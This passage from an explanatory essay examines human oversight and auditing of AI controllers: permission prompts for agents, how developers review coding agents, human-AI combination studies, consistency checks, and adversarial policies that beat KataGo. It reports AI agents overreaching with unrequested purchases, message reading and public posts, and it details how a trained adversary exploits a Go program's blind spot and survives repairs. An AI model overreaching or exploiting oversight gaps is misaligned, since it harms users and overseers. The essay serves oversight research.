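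If controllers rejected some of their own solutions, part of their false alarm rate would come from inconsistency, and improving the machine would not remove it. If they accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', differences in style would explain another part. The second result would be more worrying for safety, because a program trained to imitate a controller with a bad habit would make the mistakes that controller was least likely to notice.

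In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions, a tool for relieving overloaded power lines, which they call the first AI-based decision aid in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It sets out evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the engineer, rather than asking for a yes or no. Unlike the system in the wildfire game that narrowed players' choices, it doesn't rely on a single score to rule options out. Another design for power grids alerts the operator in advance when the program's confidence in its own action is low, which gives the operator time to prepare.

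Both ideas are sensible. So is preparing some air traffic planning recommendations up to seven days ahead, when people have ample time to review them. For railways, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a dispatching assistant at the German railway and simulations in which learned programs reroute trains. But they present a framework rather than a trial, and they give no figures on how many bad grid or rail decisions operators catch with such tools.

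### Permission prompts

Members of the public now do a similar job when they use AI agents, language models that act through a person's email, files or bank account. The usual safeguard is a prompt for the user's approval before the agent acts. Users quickly tire of these prompts, so letting them set their own rules in advance seems natural.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed the ten actions that remained after a language model had cleared eight harmless ones. The third wrote a standing rule ("allow",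 "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

In the main preregistered comparison, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the language model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not clearly save time, because writing them also took time. The comparison was not fully randomised, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules.

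Exploratory analysis suggests that the rules failed because most of them only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and participants then usually approved the action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (67%). This rate is high partly because of selection, as the strictest users had already chosen "never" for some categories and got no prompts there. Selection can't explain the main result, which includes every action the "never" rules blocked.

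Case-by-case approval did better, but that group still approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The 40% includes telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would welcome. Thirty of the 34 people allowed that call, and without it the approval rate falls to 32%. Twelve let the agent read their private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan defines overreach by the assigned task, so even in these cases a person may have noticed that an action was extra and been happy with it. No real money or messages were at risk.

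These results fit the same framework as the physicians' decisions if we treat required actions as sound and overreach as faulty. The group asked to approve each action blocked 60% of overreach and about 6% of required actions. The table pools everyone's decisions, so *d*′ and *c* are rough, and it again sets *k* to 0.

| | Faulty share in the study | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | *L* must exceed, in the study | *L* must exceed, if 1% are faulty |
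|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Festor and colleagues | 33% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.5 | −0.20 | 0.7*C* | 35*C* |
| Users approving every action in Yan | 39% | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.16*C* | 10*C* |

In both studies, review would be worthwhile even if a wrong override did more harm than catching a fault prevented. If the controller erred only once in 100 decisions, review by the same people would be worthwhile only if a fault did at least 10 or 35 times as much harm as a wrong override, depending on the study. These ratios assume that people would stay as watchful when faults are rare, which research on complacency gives reason to doubt.

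Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who get a steady stream of prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, and that long use of such systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. They suggest adding deliberate points of friction, training overseers to recognise the signs of fatigue, and rotating them. They also warn that developers may train later models on careless approvals, which would reward behaviour that overseers should have caught. Their position paper draws on earlier research and has no new data, so it can't establish how many prompts are too many.

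A "never" rule avoids fatigue, but software still has to recognise which actions it covers. Yan tested a language model that used tools' descriptions to sort them into categories. In simulations of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A user who forbids deletion is better protected than one who chooses "ask" and then clicks "yes", but is not completely safe.

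### How developers review an agent's work

Professional programmers supervise agents as part of their job, and at least some can read everything the agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put much of their effort into preparing before the agent started a task. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drew up plans with it and broke large tasks into small ones. They reviewed the results afterwards but rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. Some who stepped in midway found that the agent didn't get back on track. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

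Review takes a lot of work because the developers didn't write the code. One participant spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Each correction can also alter other parts of the program, so the reviewer has to start again. Developers therefore take shortcuts. They check the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it, accept code because it passes the tests, skim the output for anything odd, and trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents with similar training may make the same mistake.

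The condition for review shows why shortcuts can be reasonable. In an invented example that ignores false alarms, suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious fault. Reading every line takes an hour and catches 60% of faults, while glancing at the test results takes six minutes and catches 30%.

| Time lost if a fault gets through | Net gain from reading every line | Net gain from checking test results |
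|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 100 hours | 5 hours | 2.9 hours |

Glancing over an agent's work is the better use of time for a prototype, but not for software that a bank depends on. The developers seem to understand this. One was content to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, and another read and approved every line of serious work. The danger is that someone will only glance over the bank's software too, or will believe that a glance catches 60% of faults when it catches 30%.

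The interviews record what developers say they do but don't measure how many faults they catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Larger tasks would be harder to monitor and review.

### Why combinations do worse on average

People added value in the inventory game, but they usually do not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

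The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measure the difference with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
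| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for oversight, and an experiment on three kinds of classification illustrates them. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so people's interventions made the AI's answers worse. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

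The results varied widely between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. But allowing for either of these seems unlikely to turn a loss of half a standard deviation into a gain.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the combined performance. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that explanations went with better combined results when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. This may explain the lack of an overall effect, but the reanalysis compares different experiments, so some other difference between them might account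 for the pattern. If feedback is the reason, explanations could make results worse in the field, where overseers often can't learn from an override because nobody sees what would have happened without it. A simulator that replays both choices could supply the missing feedback.

### Rare and grave errors

A lower average score doesn't prove that the overseer is useless. In the earlier example, the controller makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them faulty, and the overseer catches 6 faults but wrongly overrides 99 sound decisions. We assume here that every caught fault ends in a good decision and every wrong override in a bad one.

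| | Controller alone | With the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 89.7% |
| Total cost if a fault costs 10 and a wrong override 1 | 100 | 139 |
| Total cost if a fault costs 100 and a wrong override 1 | 1,000 | 499 |

The overseer does very badly on accuracy, but if a fault does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, the same overseer halves the total harm. An experiment that counts correct answers weights every error equally, so it can't distinguish between the last two rows. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used accuracy or error rates, which is reasonable for classifying hotel reviews or birds. For a ventilator or a gas valve, the average could be wrong about whether an overseer helps.

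Most such experiments are also too small to reliably include a rare fault. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some measured people's accuracy on as few as 15 images. If 1% of a controller's decisions are dangerous, a random sample of 15 has an 86% chance of including none of them. A sample of 500 would include only about five.

None of this shows that overseers catch grave errors. An overseer who rarely sees faults may catch far fewer than 60% of them. If the hit rate were 15% and the false alarm rate unchanged, a fault would have to do 66 times as much harm as a wrong override before review was worthwhile. Anyone who justifies human review as a way to prevent disasters therefore needs to know the hit rate for disastrous faults when they are about as rare as in practice.

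If 1% of decisions are faulty, overseers would have to review about 10,000 decisions to see 100 faults. Even then, a hit rate of 60% (the share of faults they catch) could be estimated only to within about 10 percentage points. An employer could collect the data during normal work by occasionally inserting a faulty proposal and cancelling it if the overseer approves. Airport security services already do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

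## Auditing a controller that outperforms its auditor

An employer who plants faulty proposals to test an overseer has to know that they are faulty. That is easy with a wildly excessive dose, but harder with a controller that plans better than anyone who could check it. A simple argument suggests that auditing such a controller is hopeless:

1. The controller chooses better actions than people do.
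2. To find an error, a person has to know a better action.
3. Therefore people cannot find the controller's errors.

Both premises of this argument are partly true, but not true enough to support its conclusion. If the argument were right, audits would stop working just when controllers became good enough to be worth installing.

### Better on average

A controller that outperforms its auditor on average can still make worse choices than the auditor would in some situations. In the wildfire game, people choosing among the network's top-rated tiles slightly outscored the network alone, so its highest-rated tile was probably not always the best one. An auditor only has to plan better than the controller in the situation under examination, and has more time, a simulator and knowledge of how the run ended.

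An auditor can also find some errors without knowing a better action. A passenger who can't fly a plane can tell that it has landed at the wrong airport. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know when to repair a component can see from the log that the program left a failed one unrepaired for three years. If the owner has forbidden this, it is an error regardless of the alternatives.

### Broken rules and poor long-run choices

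Anyone who can read a stated constraint and the controller's record can recognise a breach, just as a beginner can spot an illegal move by a chess champion. A model checker can find breaches before they happen.

A poor long-run choice breaks no rule. Failing to slow the wear in year 3 saves money that year and is a mistake only because it raises later costs. To call it a mistake, the auditor needs a better estimate of those costs than the controller's, at least for that decision.

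How good the estimate must be depends on the size of the mistake. Suppose an engineer's estimate of the difference in cost between two actions has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. In the invented figures for a routine year, doing nothing costs 31 and a repair 28, a difference of 3. The chance that the engineer ranks them correctly is

Φ(true difference / 20) = Φ(0.15) = 56%

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point. This is little better than tossing a coin. Close to failure, where doing nothing costs 120 more than a repair, the same engineer will practically always be right.

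A performance gap therefore hides small errors much more than large ones. Small errors can add up, and a loss of 3 units a year comes to 60 units over 20 years. But the auditor can measure that total by running the network and an alternative policy on the same simulated events, without judging any single decision.

The calculation assumes that the engineer's errors are random. If the engineer and the network both learned from the same misleading inspection records, they may make the same large mistake.

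### Contradictions that a novice can see

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one forecast must be wrong, however good Argentina is, because a team can't win without getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The auditor finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers, and then looks for cases where the program's answers break that relation.

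The tests used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess far better than people do. It rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). None of the changes in the table should noticeably alter the rating when it is expressed from the same player's point of view.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating changes by more than 0.05 | Rating changes by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
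| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Severe contradictions are rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. The estimate fell to 0% after the move Leela recommended, which allowed White to checkmate.

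Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each answer reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest contradictions. It found fewer small contradictions than random sampling, but up to nine times as many large ones.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the answers are right, because a program that rated every chess position 0 would pass all four and still play terribly.

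Removing one kind of contradiction may also leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious mismatches between the two forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But serious mismatches between its forecasts for reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The maintenance network would be easy to test this way. If two inputs differ only in the latest reading, the expected cost of the best action should be at least as high for the input with the worse reading. An auditor could check thousands of such pairs without knowing the correct cost for any of them.

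### A yardstick with the same blind spot

Another option is to have a strong program judge each decision. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, did this for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Their measure for a single move is

Human-AI Gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move)

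where V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The same program chooses the alternative move and values both. If it estimates 62% after its own move and 58.5% after the human's, the gap is 3.5 percentage points.

That was about the average over 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, as measured by the program Leela Zero. The median was only 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounts for much of the average. The gap seems to be a sound measure of human players, since winners had smaller gaps than losers, and a player who confessed to using a program in one match averaged 1.0 in the first 50 moves of that match, compared with 2.4 in her others.

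But the gap is useless for auditing the program that calculates it, whose own moves score zero by definition. Let *e* be the amount by which the program overestimates the position after a move. Then

measured gap = true gap + *e*(program's move) − *e*(human's move)

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Program's estimate | True chance of winning | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's move | 95% | 20% | 75 |
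| Human's move | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Gap | 5 | −65 | |

The person found a far better move, but the measure counts it as a 5-point mistake. Because the program generally prefers moves with high estimates, it also tends to choose moves it overrates.

Using a second program to judge the controller helps only if the two make different errors, and they may not. Leela Zero, for example, shared a serious flaw with several other leading Go programs.

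### The weak player that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. KataGo, released in 2019, had learned by playing against itself, which one might expect to remove any weakness that an opponent could easily exploit.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It planned ahead by running KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

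The adversary first won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to end games early when it was behind under the scoring rules used for computers. A hand-written rule closed this loophole, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it found a deeper flaw. KataGo's network wrongly treated a large ring of its stones as safe, so the adversary drew KataGo into forming one and then captured it.

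This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines). At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best people. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

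Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so Go players cannot all be ranked on a single scale of skill. The argument from a performance gap fails here because ordinary players avoid an error that a far stronger program makes.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Human-AI Gap calculated with KataGo would have rated the moves that lost it the game as perfect.

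People could learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

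Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. The likely reason is that sensible opponents rarely steer a game into such positions. Anyone who did reach one and checked KataGo's evaluation would have seen a confident estimate. Watching additional ordinary games would hardly have helped. The adversary created its own positions and was rewarded only when KataGo lost, which the rules of Go determined without anyone having to judge individual moves.

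### Repairs that didn't last

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after it was trained further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of the developer's repair. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness.

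| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. People find the variations similar and equally easy to handle. Another new adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated mistake, though it did less well when KataGo searched more.

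The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary nearly failed once the program searched more (the 4% in the table), but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

After the nine rounds, the final program reliably beat all the adversaries it had trained against. An auditor who repeated only those attacks would have approved it, so each new version needs a fresh search for attacks.

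### Searching for a bad history

Although a bridge has no opponent, an auditor can similarly search over the component's wear and the measurement errors, within plausible limits, for a history in which the maintenance network costs far more than a simple repair rule does on the same events.

One such history proves little, because the simple rule may have been lucky. The auditor can determine whether the network has a fault by running paired simulations from the point where the two policies first acted differently, without needing to know the best action.

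The auditor then has to ask how often the situation occurs. A fault that causes one extra failure per million lifetimes, at a cost of 150, adds only 0.00015 to the expected cost. That figure assumes the situation arises by chance, whereas a human attacker who learns of a similar fault in a cyber-defence program can use it every time.

### What experts can learn from a stronger program

Auditors might also narrow the gap by learning from the program, as Go professionals did to some extent. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study only its moves, and Shin and colleagues found that their play hardly changed. Their play clearly improved after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show estimated chances of winning and planned continuations. The improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves, with none visible in moves 51 to 140. Professionals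 who could not study with the programs because of military service did not improve.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning as well as its moves. That is plausible, but the open-source programs also let players test any position as often as they liked. The measure is also weak here because Leela Zero was one of the programs that professionals could study, so anyone who copied its mistakes would also have appeared to improve.

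Researchers have also tried teaching people concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity inside its network, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people did not already have. They extracted candidates from the network's internal activity, kept those that were new and teachable, and taught them to four grandmasters.

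According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, first unaided, then with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally on new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points from the first stage to the last, although they failed to learn one of the concepts. If the stages were equally long, each had 12 to 16 puzzles, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. The sample was small and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end.

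The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it shows that top players can learn to choose the program's moves in positions where they previously did not. This should help an auditor avoid objecting to good moves that look odd. The study does not show that an auditor would notice when AlphaZero is wrong, and an auditor who learned only from the program might pick up its blind spots.

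### Advice for someone who must play on

A correct estimate of the best action can still mislead an auditor if it assumes the wrong person will carry on afterwards. Suppose a chess player has two moves to choose from. The sharp move wins by force if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. The quiet move leads to a draw between perfect players, but this player would score 0.6 on average with it against an opponent of similar strength, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

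| Chance of finding each difficult move | Average score after the sharp move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | Quiet move |
| 95% | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | Sharp move |
| 100% | 1 | Sharp move |

A chess engine recommends the sharp move to everyone because it picks the action with the highest Q\*(*s*, *a*), the expected result if a perfect player continues from situation *s* after action *a*. This is the notation used earlier for costs, except that higher values are now better. Someone who gets one piece of advice and then plays on alone needs the action with the highest Qᴴ(*s*, *a*), the expected result if that person continues.

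*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) estimated Qᴴ from 256 million positions in online chess games. Its network predicts the next move and the final result for players of a given rating. In simulations where a player received one piece of advice at a random point in a game, the network's move raised the win rate of weak players (rated 800) by over 2 percentage points more than the move chosen by Stockfish, a top chess engine. For strong players (rated 2400), the advantage was about 0.3 points. When advice came often enough, Stockfish's moves did better, because the simulated player was no longer making most of the decisions.

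Twenty people then played 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the new method or by the model of ordinary human play, and the person continued alone. Among players rated below 2000, the new method's moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's (p < 0.001), by more than 35 percentage points in the weakest group. At the highest ratings, the two did about equally well.

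These differences are much larger than they would be in ordinary play, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. The players also could not reject the advice. But the experiment shows that in some positions a perfect player's best move is bad advice for a weaker player.

An auditor who compared every recommendation with Stockfish's would therefore mark some good advice as faulty. Similarly, a maintenance plan that saves money by postponing a repair to exactly year 15 may be optimal if a program will reliably order the repair on time, but a poor choice if the owner's engineers often run a year late. The auditor has to know who will make the later decisions before judging an action.

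### Which audits survive

Audits survive a performance gap when something other than the auditor's skill at planning decides whether there is an error.

| Kind of audit | What settles the matter | If the controller plans better than the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Checking stated constraints | The rule and the record | Still works |
| Comparing total costs in simulation | The simulator's score | Still works, if the simulator and the score are right |
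| Looking for contradictions | Logic | Still works, but misses consistent errors |
| Adversarial search | The result of the game or simulation | Still works, but finding nothing proves little |
| Comparing single actions with another program's | That program's estimates | Fails where both programs make the same error |
| Judging single actions by expert opinion | The expert's estimates | Fails except for large errors |

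Most of the methods that still work need many simulated runs or a long search, so a supervisor with only a few seconds can do little more than check constraints. But the supervisor doesn't have to plan better than the controller to override it when it is about to break a safety limit, provided the replacement action is safe.
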